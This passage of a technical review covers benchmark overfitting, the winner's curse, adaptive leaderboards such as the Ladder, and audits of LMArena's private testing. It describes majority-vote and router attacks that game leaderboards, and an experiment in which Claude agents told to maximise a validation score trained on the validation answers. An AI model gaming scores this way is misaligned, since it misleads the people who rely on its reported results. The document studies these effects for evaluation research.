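| LiveBench, instruction following | 50 | 81 | 86.8 | 82.9 | 19 |
| WildBench (users' requests) | 988 | 63 | 79.8 | 79.7 | 2 |

Across the 14 benchmarks, the corrections to the top score ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. Seven were larger than 1 point, and the largest were for benchmarks with only 50 tasks. Twelve benchmarks had more than one entry in the top tier.

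The top score on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points. Xu and colleagues estimate that the later leaders' scores are inflated by 0.9 points, and seven of the rises were smaller than that. Those seven rises could still reflect real improvement, because each new record replaced an older one that was probably inflated too, and the two errors partly cancel. But a rise of half a point is weak evidence that the new entry is better.

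Two checks suggest that the correction works reasonably well on average. In the first, Xu and colleagues split each benchmark in half, ranked the entries on one half and scored them again on the other. The correction reduced the winner's average error from 2.38 to 0.73 points. In the second, they simulated benchmarks resembling SWE-bench Verified, where they knew the true scores, and the correction reduced the average error from 1.41 to 0.21 points.

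The method assumes a fixed set of models and tasks drawn independently from one population. The proof assumes that the models fall into groups of exactly equal ability with clear gaps between the groups. Real leaderboards depart from these assumptions. For example, tasks from the same code project may be easy or hard for the same models. When Xu and colleagues let all the tasks from a project vary together, the correction for first place on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 1.12 to 1.16 points, but the top tier shrank from 13 entries to four. (The 0.9 points above is an average over the two tied places.) So the estimate of the inflation is fairly robust, but the number of entries tied for the lead depends heavily on how the tasks are related.

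The correction can also be too large when the leader is clearly ahead. In the example with accuracies of 50% and 60%, it subtracts about 0.18 points although the true overstatement is almost zero. It accounts only for chance in which tasks are in the benchmark, not for variation between runs of the same model, contamination, adaptive overfitting or selective reporting.

A longer test reduces the expected score inflation only slowly, because the standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of tasks. Xu and colleagues estimate that SWE-bench Verified would need about 2,500 tasks to cut the expected inflation to half a point, and about 63,000 to cut it to a tenth of a point.

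### When models depend on earlier scores

The winner's curse arises even if developers look at the scores only once. In practice they change the model in response to the scores and test again, sometimes reusing the same questions for years. Statisticians call the study of this kind of reuse adaptive data analysis.

The simplest case is a list of k models that developers fix before they see any scores. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, start from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how often the average of n independent results strays far from its true value. For one model, the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²n). The chance that at least one of k models has such an error is at most k times as large:

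P(any of the k scores is off by more than ε) ≤ 2k × exp(−2ε²n).

This step, adding up the chances of the separate errors, is the union bound. To be 95% sure that all the scores are within ε of the truth, it is enough to have

ε = √(ln(2k/0.05)/(2n)).

With 5,000 test questions, ε is 1.9 points for one model, 3.3 points for a thousand and 4.2 points for a million. The number of models matters little because only its logarithm enters the formula. If developers did fix their models in advance, they could compare enormous numbers of them on one test set.

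Hoeffding's inequality doesn't apply directly to a model that depends on earlier scores. Those scores contain information about the test questions, so the model isn't independent of the questions.

One remedy is to count every model that the developer might have submitted. If each reply from the leaderboard can take r values, the second model can take r forms, the third r², and the kth r^(k−1). The logarithm of this number grows in proportion to k, so the guaranteed bound on the error grows roughly with √(k/n) instead of √(ln(k)/n). For a thousand submissions and 5,000 questions, this bound is too large to be useful.

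Blum and Hardt show that the danger is real by describing an attack on a competition in which every answer is 0 or 1:

1. Submit k lists of random answers.
2. Keep the lists that are at least half right.
3. For each question, submit the answer that most of the kept lists give.

Each kept list does slightly better than chance on these questions, and the majority vote combines those small advantages. With 4,000 questions and 500 lists of random answers, a normal approximation gives the majority-vote list a score of about 58%. The best single random list would score only about 52.4%, which is the ordinary winner's curse. On new questions, both would be right half the time.

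Blum and Hardt simulated the attack on a scoring system like that of Kaggle, which hosts machine-learning competitions. The gap between the reported score and the true accuracy grew with the number of submissions, while accuracy on 8,000 other questions stayed near 50%.

A team that combines many small changes to a language model, keeping each one because the score went up slightly, may unintentionally do something similar to submitting random answers.

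### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt's remedy is a leaderboard, the Ladder, that reveals less about each submission's score. If a new submission beats the best score so far by more than a step size η, the Ladder publishes the new score, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old best score, and the participant learns only that the submission wasn't a clear improvement.

This works because clear improvements are rare. Scores run from 0 to 1, so the best score can rise by η at most about 1/η times. To describe the whole history of replies, one only has to list the rounds in which the score rose and the new value each time. That takes at most

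(1/η + 2) × log₂(4k/η) bits.

The union bound then has to cover only the models that such short histories could produce. With a well-chosen step size, the error is at most on the order of (ln(kn)/n)^(1/3), which again depends on the number of submissions only through its logarithm. The attack with random lists also becomes much weaker. Each new record makes the next one less likely, so k random lists produce only about log k records to combine.

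The guarantee covers only the best score so far. This restriction is necessary because, under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can accurately score every model in a very long, adaptively chosen series. The guarantee is also weak for benchmarks of ordinary size. With 1,000 submissions and 5,000 questions, Blum and Hardt's formula allows an error of about 21 points at 95% confidence, even with a good choice of step size. The formula shows how the risk grows with the number of submissions, but it is far too loose to correct a score. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) adds that participants can weaken the protection by opening several accounts, since the number of questions needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts.

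Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size, publishing a new score only if it improves on the previous best by more than one standard error of the difference between the two submissions. They applied it to 1,785 real submissions from a Kaggle competition, and the ranking near the top hardly changed. The competition had shown little overfitting, so the result mainly shows that the Ladder does little harm to an ordinary ranking.

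The Ladder may also help explain why studies of heavily reused benchmarks have often found less overfitting than the worst case allows. Researchers who use a test set only to check whether a new model clearly beats the previous best are in effect following the Ladder's rule, even if the leaderboard publishes every score.

### The description-length bound

The proof for the Ladder counts possible histories, and the same idea works for any short description of a model. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, state it as follows. Before anyone sees the test data, fix a set of M possible descriptions and a rule that turns each description into a model without using the test data. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every one of these models has a test score within

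√(ln(2M/δ)/(2n))

of its true accuracy. A description of b bits allows M = 2^b possibilities, so the square of the guaranteed error grows in proportion to b. The number of models that developers tried along the way doesn't matter, as long as the final one has a short description of this kind.

Choosing one model from a million candidates can build at most about 20 bits of information into a design. The same count also limits how closely the choice can fit the test set. With 5,000 questions and 95% confidence, 20 bits allow an error of 4.2 points, which equals the union bound for a million fixed models. A process that gets little information from the test set therefore can't fit it closely or transfer much information from it into a design.

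Bertran and colleagues apply the bound to a stricter Ladder that answers each submission only with "improved" or "not improved". They allow at most 50 submissions and stop after seven improvements. The first submission always counts as an improvement, so the other six can fall in any of the remaining 49 rounds, which gives about 14 million possible histories. With 5,000 questions, the error is guaranteed to be at most 2.4 points at the first improvement and 4.7 points at the seventh. These margins are still wider than many gaps on leaderboards, but they are much more useful than the general guarantee for the Ladder.

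The bound also applies when a developer passes on only a written recipe, such as a 32-token prompt, and somebody else builds the model from it without seeing the test data. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 test questions, the bound guarantees an error of at most about 20 points. Bertran and colleagues point out that such figures are too pessimistic because they treat every string of tokens as equally likely. Real recipes consist of familiar choices, such as a standard optimiser and a common batch size, and a better way of counting would give those choices shorter descriptions. How to do this for prompts written by AI agents is an open question.

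The recipe must produce the model without using the benchmark. An instruction to use the 32-layer network can meet this condition. Released weights that developers adjusted after every test don't, because they may contain information about the test questions. The bound is therefore more reassuring for a design that others retrain from scratch than for weights that they copy.

### Leaderboards with several rankings

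The Ladder assumes one ranking and that new records are rare. Comparison tables for language models usually contain many benchmarks, and users may also care about safety or cost. Allouah and Duchi study a leaderboard that scores each model on d criteria and lets users choose the weights, so each set of weights produces its own ranking.

They give an example with two criteria, where lower scores are better. Three successive models score (0.1, 0.9), (0.4, 0.4) and (0.9, 0.1). With equal weights, their averages are 0.5, 0.4 and 0.5, so the second model sets a record and the third leaves it unchanged. But the third model is the best so far for a user who cares only about the second criterion. To serve this user, a leaderboard has to reveal the third model's score, and submitters can use each revealed score to guide their next submission.

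The number of models that can take the lead one after another, each by a clear margin under some set of weights, can grow exponentially with the number of criteria. Allouah and Duchi use this to work out how many test questions a leaderboard needs to report the best score accurately after k submissions, each of which may depend on earlier feedback. The requirement grows with log k when the number of criteria is fixed, but with √k once the number of criteria is a large enough multiple of log k. For a million submissions, the natural logarithm is about 14 and the square root is 1,000, although constant factors also affect the number of questions needed. The √k requirement remains even if the leaderboard publishes only the name of an approximately best model.

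Allouah and Duchi then attacked saved results from four collections of language-model benchmarks, including LiveBench and the Open LLM Leaderboard. They built thousands of "routers", each of which used a random rule to send each question to one of the same two real models. They submitted the routers, kept those that received favourable feedback and combined them by majority vote, much as in Blum and Hardt's attack.

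In one version, the leaderboard published only new records in the overall score. In the other, it published a router's results on every task, unless an earlier entry had been at least as good on all of them and better on at least one. The attack succeeded if the final router came first on the reused questions but not on questions held back for checking. Averaged over the four collections, the attack succeeded in 48.5% of trials when the leaderboard published only overall records and in 95.2% when it published results by task. The final router never came first on the held-back questions.

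These were deliberate attacks with up to 32,768 submissions, and the published results left out many that real leaderboards would show. They show that detailed feedback can mislead, but not that it misleads developers trying to build better models, a question Allouah and Duchi leave open. To answer it, researchers would have to find out which comparisons guided later models and test whether the gains hold up on new questions.

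## Controlled experiments on choosing models by benchmark

The first tests of whether benchmark gains hold on new questions used image classifiers. In *Do CIFAR-10 Classifiers Generalize to CIFAR-10?* (2018) and *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily reused benchmarks, CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNet (1,000 classes). They followed the original procedures closely, yet accuracy fell by 3 to 15% on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14% on ImageNet. But the order of the models hardly changed, and each point gained on the old test corresponded to more than a point on the new one. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), by Moritz Hardt and Benjamin Recht, explains why this counts against adaptive overfitting. Newer models had more time to adapt to the old test, so overfitting should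 have made them lose more accuracy on the new one, but on CIFAR-10 they lost less. Accuracy probably fell because the new images were somewhat harder. In 2019, Roelofs and colleagues also compared public and final rankings in more than a hundred Kaggle competitions and found little overfitting.

These studies looked at models that people had already chosen. Nobody had recorded everything the developers tried, and nobody could observe what they would have chosen with different feedback. An experiment can control both the options and the feedback.

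### AI agents in place of researchers

Bertran and colleagues suspected that old benchmarks remain reliable because successful recipes are short. Their description-length bound implies that short recipes can overfit only a little. To test this explanation, they replaced the human researcher with AI agents, which can start each run with no memory of earlier ones. Every agent was an instance of Anthropic's Claude Opus that could write and run code.

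The agents worked on eight datasets. Five were classification tasks: census records, artificial gene data, the sentiment of short texts, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The other three involved generating images, predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, and training a small language model. Each dataset had a training set, a validation set whose scores guided the search, and a holdout set that no agent saw. The experiment went as follows:

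1. An agent called the explorer edits a training script, trains a model and receives its validation score. It repeats this up to several hundred times.
2. Whenever the explorer sets a new record, another agent reads its logs and code and writes down the recipe in at most 64 tokens, or 32 in a stricter version.
3. A fresh agent, the reproducer, receives only this prompt, the training data and some starter code. It trains a model without seeing any validation data or scores.
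4. The experimenters compare the reproducer's validation score with the explorer's.

The prompts are in dense shorthand. One for the language model begins "12L 768 6h128", which means 12 layers, a width of 768 and 6 attention heads of size 128. If the explorer had set its record by fitting quirks of the validation examples, a prompt this short should fail to reproduce that record.

The explorers' validation and holdout scores stayed close on all eight datasets. The explorers set 41 records. With either prompt length, the reproducers came within 5% of the explorer's score or beat it on 38 of them. Two of the three failures were on ImageNet and one was on CIFAR-10. Reproducers that received an empty prompt did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt, so the prompts conveyed useful information. One language-model recipe with about 30 non-default settings still worked when the agents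 cut it to 16 tokens. At 8 tokens it lost the batch size and other settings, and the results got much worse.

In another version, the explorer learned only whether each model beat the previous best, as in a strict form of the Ladder. This explorer did at least as well on the holdout sets as those that saw full scores. Bertran and colleagues suggest that the agents rarely needed an exact score because they were mostly choosing between strategies that differed a lot. On the classification tasks, the description-length bound gave 95% error margins of 0.6 to 2.5 points, and the actual gaps between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

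Bertran and colleagues also tried to make the agents overfit. They told the explorer that its "SOLE OBJECTIVE" was to maximise the validation score and let it read the validation examples and their answers. They also shrank the validation set on several tasks, for example from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10. The agents soon trained on the validation examples. In 38 of 102 records, the validation score was more than 10% better than the holdout score. Reproducers with prompts of up to 128 tokens fell more than 5% short of the explorer in all 38 cases and in 6 of the other 64, so the short-prompt test caught every badly overfitted model and wrongly flagged 9% of the rest.

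### What the agents show about human research

The experiment supports one explanation of why old benchmarks have held up well. Human researchers also pass on recipes, and if their recipes are as short as the agents' prompts, they leave little room for overfitting. The experiment also shows that hundreds of rounds of ordinary feedback do not necessarily cause serious overfitting.

The experiment is much less informative about small effects. At 94% accuracy, a reproducer could fall 4.7 points short and still pass the 5% test, while neighbouring models on a leaderboard often differ by less than a point. In the overfitting condition, the agents trained on the answers, which is far cruder than gradually adapting to scores. That condition also changed both the instructions and the access to data, so it can't show how much overfitting competitive pressure alone would cause.

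The main experiment also used large validation sets, with 5,000 to 50,000 examples for the classification tasks. By comparison, HumanEval has 164 problems, and several leaderboards for AI agents have only 50 tasks. Each explorer also worked alone, while thousands of people may use a public benchmark for years.

Overfitting from before the experiment is even harder to rule out. Claude has learned which designs do well on CIFAR-10, and Bertran and colleagues took both their validation and their holdout images from CIFAR-10's standard test set. If researchers have collectively overfitted to that test set, both scores would be too high and the gap between them would stay small. Claude's background knowledge also helps keep the prompts short, because a single word can refer to a method that took the field years of trials to find. Bertran and colleagues acknowledge that Claude may also have memorised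 some of the validation data, and suggest repeating the work with data newer than the model.

### Tuning on the test set

*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert, 2026) studied the common shortcut of tuning hyperparameters on the test set. Hyperparameters are settings that developers choose before training, such as the learning rate. The textbook method is to tune them on a validation set and save the test set for the final score, but many well-known projects used the same data for both. For example, the developers of RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, kept the checkpoint that scored best on a public part of the GLUE benchmark and reported its score on that same part.

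Fregonara and colleagues tested eight networks on each of five tasks. These were CIFAR-10, a simplified digit-recognition task (MNIST-1D), and three GLUE tasks, which involve judging whether one text follows from another (RTE), whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). They did 30 runs per network on each task. In each run, they drew new training, validation and test sets from the pooled data and trained the network with 30 random combinations of settings. This produced 36,000 trained models in total. For each run, they compared the test score of the combination that did best on the validation set with that of the combination that did best on the test set. The difference measures how much tuning on the test set inflates the score.

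| Task | Average inflation, by network (points) | Ranking if all eight networks use test tuning | Networks that overtake a rival if only they use test tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST-1D | 0.72 to 1.56 | unchanged | 3 of 8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.08 to 0.18 | unchanged | 1 of 8 |
| RTE | 1.26 to 2.81 | unchanged | 5 of 8 |
| MRPC | 0.99 to 1.58 | one neighbouring pair swaps | 5 of 8 |
| CoLA | 0.20 to 0.85 | one neighbouring pair swaps | 4 of 8 |

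Rankings change little if everyone tunes on the test set, because all the scores rise by similar amounts. The two pairs that swapped places were only 0.30 and 0.14 points apart. Rankings are much less reliable if one developer tunes on the test set and the others don't. On RTE, test tuning raised BERT's score from 67.85 to 69.60, enough to move it from fifth place to third if its rivals kept their validation-tuned scores. A leaderboard that doesn't disclose how models were tuned can therefore favour less careful developers.

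These rankings are averages over 30 runs, but a comparison table often shows only one. Within a single run, switching all eight networks to test tuning reversed the order of 1.0 to 3.6 of the 28 pairs on average, depending on the task. Chance differences in the data and the random settings changed the ranking more than test tuning did, since two runs that both used validation tuning disagreed on 2.5 to 7.2 pairs.

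Fregonara and colleagues also tested the selected CIFAR-10 settings on 2,000 new images. The advantage of tuning on the test set was no longer distinguishable from noise, so the inflation came from settings that happened to suit the original test images.

The main limitation is that the search drew each combination of settings at random, regardless of earlier scores, so the experiment measured the winner's curse but not adaptive overfitting. Fregonara and colleagues point out that a developer who uses each score to decide what to try next might inflate the result more.

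### Small runs as a guide to large ones

Even a fair comparison of small trial models can lead developers to choose the wrong training recipe if its result doesn't hold at full size. They rarely discover the mistake, because they don't train the losing recipes at full size.

Magnusson, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, trained large models on the losing recipes as well. They used 25 collections of training text and models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion weights. With three random seeds for each combination, this came to 1,050 models. They ranked the 25 recipes by the largest models' average score on ten multiple-choice benchmarks and checked how well smaller models predicted this ranking:

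decision accuracy = (pairs of recipes that small and large models put in the same order) / (all pairs).

Predictions based on models with 150 million weights identified the better recipe in about 80% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance, using roughly 2% of the computation needed for the largest models. That is a good result for so little computation, but 25 recipes form 300 pairs, so about 60 of the predictions were wrong.

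How much these errors matter depends on which pairs they affect. Viola (2026), in *Ninety-Six Percent Correct*, calculates the largest loss possible at a given level of agreement. With 25 recipes, a small model can rank the worst one first by misordering only 24 of the 300 pairs, so a decision accuracy of 92% doesn't rule out the worst possible choice. This is an extreme case, and errors are more likely between recipes that are nearly equal. But decision accuracy counts every misordered pair equally, however far apart the two recipes are, so it can't show on its own how serious the errors were.

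Some benchmarks are useful for comparing models at much smaller scales than others. On ARC Easy, a set of school science questions, small runs consistently predicted the ranking with about a hundred-thousandth of the full-size run's computation. HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible continuation of a text, required far more, and BoolQ was almost useless at every smaller size. Teams that rely on small runs can therefore select more reliably for abilities that appear early.

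A recipe that does worse than its rivals in small models can also do better in larger ones. In *Selecting Repetition Counts Across Model Scales in Data-Constrained Pretraining* (2026), models with 35 million weights had a lower loss when the training text from Wikipedia was repeated 36 times than 24 times, but at 80 million weights, 24 repetitions were better. Developers often try to predict such reversals with a scaling law, a curve that they fit to results at several small sizes and extend to the target size. Magnusson and colleagues tried eight versions of this method, and none predicted better than ranking the recipes at one small size with the same amount of computation.

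### The learning rate can change the winner

Magnusson and colleagues used the same training settings for all recipes at a given size. Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Can Small Training Runs Reliably Guide Data Curation?* that this seemingly fair practice can mislead, because companies tune the full-size model's settings to the data they have chosen. Recipes should therefore be compared by how well each does with its own best settings.

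They trained a model with 125 million weights on DCLM, a large collection of web text, and on a version from which they had removed duplicates more strictly. DCLM won at one learning rate and lost at a slightly higher one. A formula for a single training step suggests why:

change in validation loss ≈ −η × alignment + (η²/2) × curvature,

where η is the learning rate. Alignment measures how much a step that improves predictions of the training text also improves predictions of the validation text. Curvature measures how quickly that benefit changes as the step gets longer. At a very low learning rate, η² is tiny and alignment decides which dataset wins. At a higher rate, the curvature term can reverse the order.

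Wang and colleagues therefore recommend a very low learning rate for small trial runs. They tested 23 recipes on the small model and on a model with 1 billion weights, which they tuned separately for each recipe. At a common learning rate of 0.0003, many recipes ranked differently at the two sizes. At 0.00001, the correlation between the two rankings was above 0.95. The low rate would be a poor choice for a finished model, but these runs are only used to rank the data.

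*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) cites a case in which developers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from runs that used a thousandth of the computation. It also notes that small runs alone can't establish that their results will hold at larger scale, so someone has to train larger models to check.

DataDecide and the learning-rate study compare sets of training text. They do not measure how often small trials reject an architecture that would have done well at full size, though that error rate matters more for understanding which learners survive.

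### Noise between checkpoints

Scores also vary within a single training run. Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (*Signal and Noise*, 2025) scored the last 30 checkpoints of models with 1 billion weights on ARC Challenge, a set of difficult science questions, and found a range of 1.7 points. If the scores are spread evenly around their average, the best checkpoint scores about 0.85 points above that average. A developer who selects that checkpoint and reports its score introduces a winner's curse even without comparing different models.

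To find out which benchmarks are useful for development, Heineman and colleagues defined two quantities:

signal = (highest model score − lowest model score) / average model score,

noise = standard deviation of one model's last few checkpoint scores / their average.

Neither signal nor noise predicted decision accuracy well by itself, but their ratio did, with a correlation of 0.79. A benchmark is useful when the differences between models' scores are large relative to the noise, so even a steady benchmark helps little if the models all score nearly the same. Heineman and colleagues also trained 20 models with different random seeds or orders of training data. Benchmarks that varied a lot between these runs also tended to vary a lot between checkpoints. Developers can therefore estimate the noise from the checkpoints of a single run, which takes much less compute than repeating the run.

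One simple remedy is to average the scores of the last few checkpoints instead of using only the final one. When models with 60 million parameters were used to predict the ranking of models with 1 billion, averaging raised decision accuracy from 68.9% to 71.3% on the average of 30 benchmarks. Decision accuracy rose from 92.4% to 94.0% on HellaSwag but fell from 79.9% to 79.0% on SocialIQA, a test of reasoning about social situations.

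Another remedy is to drop the noisiest parts of a benchmark. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest signal-to-noise ratios gave a decision accuracy 2.6 points higher than using all 57. Heineman and colleagues chose this subset after trying many sizes, so some of the gain may be luck. But the ratio seems to reflect question quality. Of the 20 subjects in which at least 5% of the questions contained errors, 10 were among the 20 with the lowest ratios.

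A bigger improvement came from replacing right-or-wrong scores with the probability that a model gives to the correct answer, as the Olmo 3 team did for its tiny models. Heineman and colleagues express this in bits per byte:

bits per byte = −log₂ P(correct answer) / (length of the answer in bytes).

With 150-million-parameter models as the guide, decision accuracy rose from 51% to 90% on the MATH benchmark and from 77.0% to 83.7% on the average of 30 benchmarks.

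These figures need careful interpretation because Heineman and colleagues also ranked the large models by bits per byte. Magnusson and colleagues used probabilities for the small models but ordinary accuracy for the large ones. Using probabilities raised decision accuracy from near chance to about 80% on two programming benchmarks, but it stayed near chance on two mathematics benchmarks. A team that selects by probability gets models that assign high probability to the reference solution, and in mathematics these may not be the models that solve more problems.

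### How the Olmo 3 team used these methods

The Olmo 3 team (Ettinger and colleagues) measured noise in benchmark scores over the last 50 checkpoints of an earlier model with 13 billion parameters. As a result, they switched from samples of 1,000 questions to full benchmarks where they could. They also removed CruxEval, which tests whether a model can predict what a program does, from the coding average because it added too much noise.

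Progress during the long training runs was also hard to measure, because a high learning rate depresses the scores of checkpoints partway through a run. For the smaller Olmo 3 model, the team branched off from the main run at intervals and lowered the learning rate to zero on each branch before testing. This took too much compute for the larger model, so the team averaged the weights of four checkpoints taken 1,000 steps apart and tested the result. Averaging weights, unlike averaging scores, creates a new model, which may perform differently from any of the four checkpoints.

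The team also tested whether the blend of training text it had chosen using 30-million-weight models still helped at 1 billion weights. Compared with the original proportions of the text, the blend improved the average by 0.056 bits per byte, although results got worse on 13 of 54 tasks. The team didn't train the larger models on other blends, so the experiment doesn't show whether it had chosen the best one.

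### Tests held back until the end

While developing Olmo 2, the Allen Institute held back some benchmarks from its development decisions, as it later did for Olmo 3. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) reports that gains on the benchmarks used for those decisions largely carried over to the ones held back.

Ettinger and colleagues report scores for the next generation that support the same conclusion. Between the 32-billion-weight versions of Olmo 2 and Olmo 3, the average score on the mathematics benchmarks used in development rose by 8.0 points, and the score on the held-back mathematics test rose by 7.6. The corresponding gains in coding were 19.2 and 13.6 points. Most of the improvement was therefore not specific to the tests the team used to guide development.

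Olmo 3's lead over Marin 32B, another fully open model, held up less well. In mathematics it fell from 12.6 points on the development benchmarks to 2.9 on the held-back test, and in coding it fell from 8.9 to 4.5. Overfitting to the development benchmarks could have caused this, and so could training data aimed at them, such as the problems the team modelled on those in MATH. But the held-back tests also differ in content and difficulty, so the same difference in ability could produce a smaller gap in scores. Olmo 2's developers also note that rivals may have used the held-back tests in their own development.

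Closed laboratories publish little evidence of this kind. According to Wang and colleagues, data teams at the leading companies routinely use small models to choose training data, but outsiders can't check how often those choices are wrong. *DataDecide*, *Signal and Noise* and the Olmo reports all come largely from the Allen Institute, and the decision accuracies are for target models with about 1 billion weights. Nobody outside the companies knows whether a figure like 80% applies to commercial models, which are far larger.

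## Audits and histories of public leaderboards

Outsiders rarely see how a company chooses among its own models, but they can check a public leaderboard's records of votes, entries and removals. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Shivalika Singh and colleagues from Cohere Labs, the Allen Institute and several universities used such records to audit Arena, then known as Chatbot Arena. Their audit covers 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025.

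Singh and colleagues worked with about two million votes, most of which came from public data. They added old versions of the leaderboard, prompts that Arena had sent to Cohere's models, and 5,800 comparisons that they collected from the site themselves in early 2025. They disclose that Cohere, which competes in the ranking, had a complaint of its own. Its open-weight model Aya Expanse seemed to come up less often than closed models, and when Cohere asked about this in November 2024, it learned that some companies were privately testing several variants of a model at once.

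### Private tests before a release

In the collected comparisons, unnamed models' replies to questions about their identity helped match the models to companies. Meta tested 27 unreleased models in March 2025, shortly before it released Llama 4, and another 16 on Arena's separate leaderboard for images. Google tested 10 between January and March. The start-up Reka tested one, and academic laboratories tested none. A company didn't have to release these variants or publish their scores, so it could try many and enter only the best.

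Singh and colleagues suspect that companies were already testing several unreleased models at once before the period their data covers. On 14 November 2024 a Google model took first place on Arena, on 20 November an OpenAI model replaced it, and a day later a different Google model took the lead. A company can't develop a new model in a week, so Google was probably testing several at once. Pre-release testing was common by the second anniversary of Arena's first rankings, when LMArena's *Celebrating Community Impact* reported more than 300 pre-release tests and more than 400 public models.

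LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* denies any favouritism. Any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for, and large companies tested more because they built more. LMArena had also helped Cohere test nine unreleased models since January 2025, two to three times as many as xAI or OpenAI. (Singh and colleagues count four on the main leaderboard, all for their own experiments. LMArena's count includes image models.)

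LMArena also denies that its policy was secret, noting that it published rules for unreleased models on 1 March 2024. But in the same reply, it promises that a future version of the policy will "explicitly state" that developers may test several variants. The earlier rules apparently left this out, so a small laboratory could have read them without learning that it could test more than one. The records don't show whether academic laboratories stayed away for that reason or because they had nothing to test.

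### How much private testing can raise a rating

Picking the best of several private results produces a winner's curse, as it does on any benchmark. Singh and colleagues simulated the effect by giving a family of variants an average rating of 1,200 and recording the best score as the number of variants grew. The gain is about 50 points for 20 variants in the text of their report, but about 100 points for 10 variants in a summary box.

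LMArena replied that the simulation was unrelated to its site. A technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the original plot only drew numbers from bell curves, so its result depended entirely on the spread the researchers chose. The report's text now describes a simulation that generates votes and fits the Bradley–Terry model to them. In LMArena's own simulation, a company that tested 50 variants with 3,000 votes each gained about 11 points.

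The two estimates differ so much mainly because they assume different things about the variants. Let σ be the standard error of each rating and τ the standard deviation of the variants' true ratings. If both follow bell curves, the best of N variants should score above the family's average by

gain = m(N) × √(σ² + τ²),

where m(N) is the winner's-curse multiplier, the average largest of N standard normal draws. The share of this gain that reflects a real difference is τ²/(σ² + τ²).

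LMArena simulated identical variants, so τ was zero and the whole gain was luck. Since m(50) is 2.25, a gain of 11 points corresponds to a standard error of about 5 points. For 20 variants, m(20) is 1.87, so a gain of 50 points requires a combined spread of about 27 points. If chance in the votes contributes a spread of only 5 points, about 97% of the gain reflects voters' real preference for the chosen variant. LMArena's claim that luck adds little is therefore consistent with a company gaining a lot by testing many different variants.

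Whether that is a problem depends on what the ranking is for. LMArena argues that a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Singh and colleagues are more concerned with the comparison between companies. In another simulation, they showed that a developer with the weaker family of models can overtake a rival by testing several and publishing the best, if the rival enters only one. The winning model's rating may be accurate, but its rank is then poor evidence that its developer builds better models.

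Singh and colleagues also tested private selection on the live site by entering the same 8-billion-parameter model twice without telling Arena that the entries were identical. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models in between. LMArena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlap. They do overlap, and if they are 95% margins, identical models would differ by at least 17 points about a quarter of the time. But a developer that may keep the better of two scores benefits from such chance differences.

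In a second test, they entered two versions of a model with 32 billion weights, each slightly better on different benchmarks. The versions scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about 3% of the time, so voters probably preferred one version. Developers often have several such candidates at the end of a project, and a clear lead on Arena can determine which one they release.

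Finally, LMArena argues that the inflation from luck disappears as new votes come in. If the votes from the private test continue to count, the inflation shrinks roughly in proportion to their share of the total. An 11-point error based on 3,000 votes falls to about 6.6 points after 2,000 new votes and to about 1.1 points after 27,000. New votes correct the chosen variant's rating but don't bring back the variants the company dropped.

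### Llama 4 Maverick

When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, the version ranked on LMArena differed from the one people could download. The ranked version, Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental, reached second place behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. According to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*, many users assumed it was the public model, then noticed that the released Maverick lacked the lively, emoji-filled answers they had seen on LMArena.

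LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons, in which the experimental version gave longer and more engaging answers. It said Meta should have made clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference", according to a statement reproduced by the software developer Simon Willison (2025). LMArena also added the released version to the leaderboard, and TechCrunch reported that it ranked 32nd.

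A fall from 2nd to 32nd is far too large for a winner's curse to explain. Voters did prefer the experimental version, but developers could learn little from that preference about the model they could actually use. The fall also shows that a leaderboard based on votes can select for friendly, detailed answers, which may please a visitor who compares two replies for a minute but annoy someone who has to read hundreds at work.

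In this case, both versions were public enough to compare, but the other private variants left much less evidence. Singh and colleagues could count Meta's entries but had no access to their final scores, so they couldn't calculate how much selection had raised the rating of any Llama 4 model. They also couldn't tell which variant Meta would have released without Arena. For that, they would have needed Meta's internal comparisons and the weights of the rejected variants, to test them elsewhere. An audit of this kind can prove that a company had the opportunity to select for votes, but not that the opportunity changed the model it released.

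### Unequal shares of votes and prompts

Entering a model on Arena also gives its developer data. A company that hosts its own model receives every prompt that visitors send to the model. Developers whose models were hosted by others often had to rely on public data or ask Arena for 20% of the data involving their models.

Singh and colleagues estimate that OpenAI received 20.4% of all Arena data and Google 19.2%. Together with Meta and Anthropic, they received 62.8%, or 68 times the share of the leading academic and non-profit laboratories. The shares differ partly because Arena shows some models more often than others. On their busiest days, single models from Google and OpenAI appeared in up to 34% of comparisons, while no Reka model exceeded 3.3%. Companies also collect more data by testing more private variants. When Cohere went from one variant to three, the share of prompts it collected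 rose from 5.9% to 19.4%.

LMArena explained that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. This is a reasonable policy for a website, but it gives the leading companies more material for improving their next models. Arena's organisers had earlier proposed choosing pairs of models mainly by how uncertain their ratings were, which would direct more votes to those with few. Singh and colleagues recommended returning to that method.

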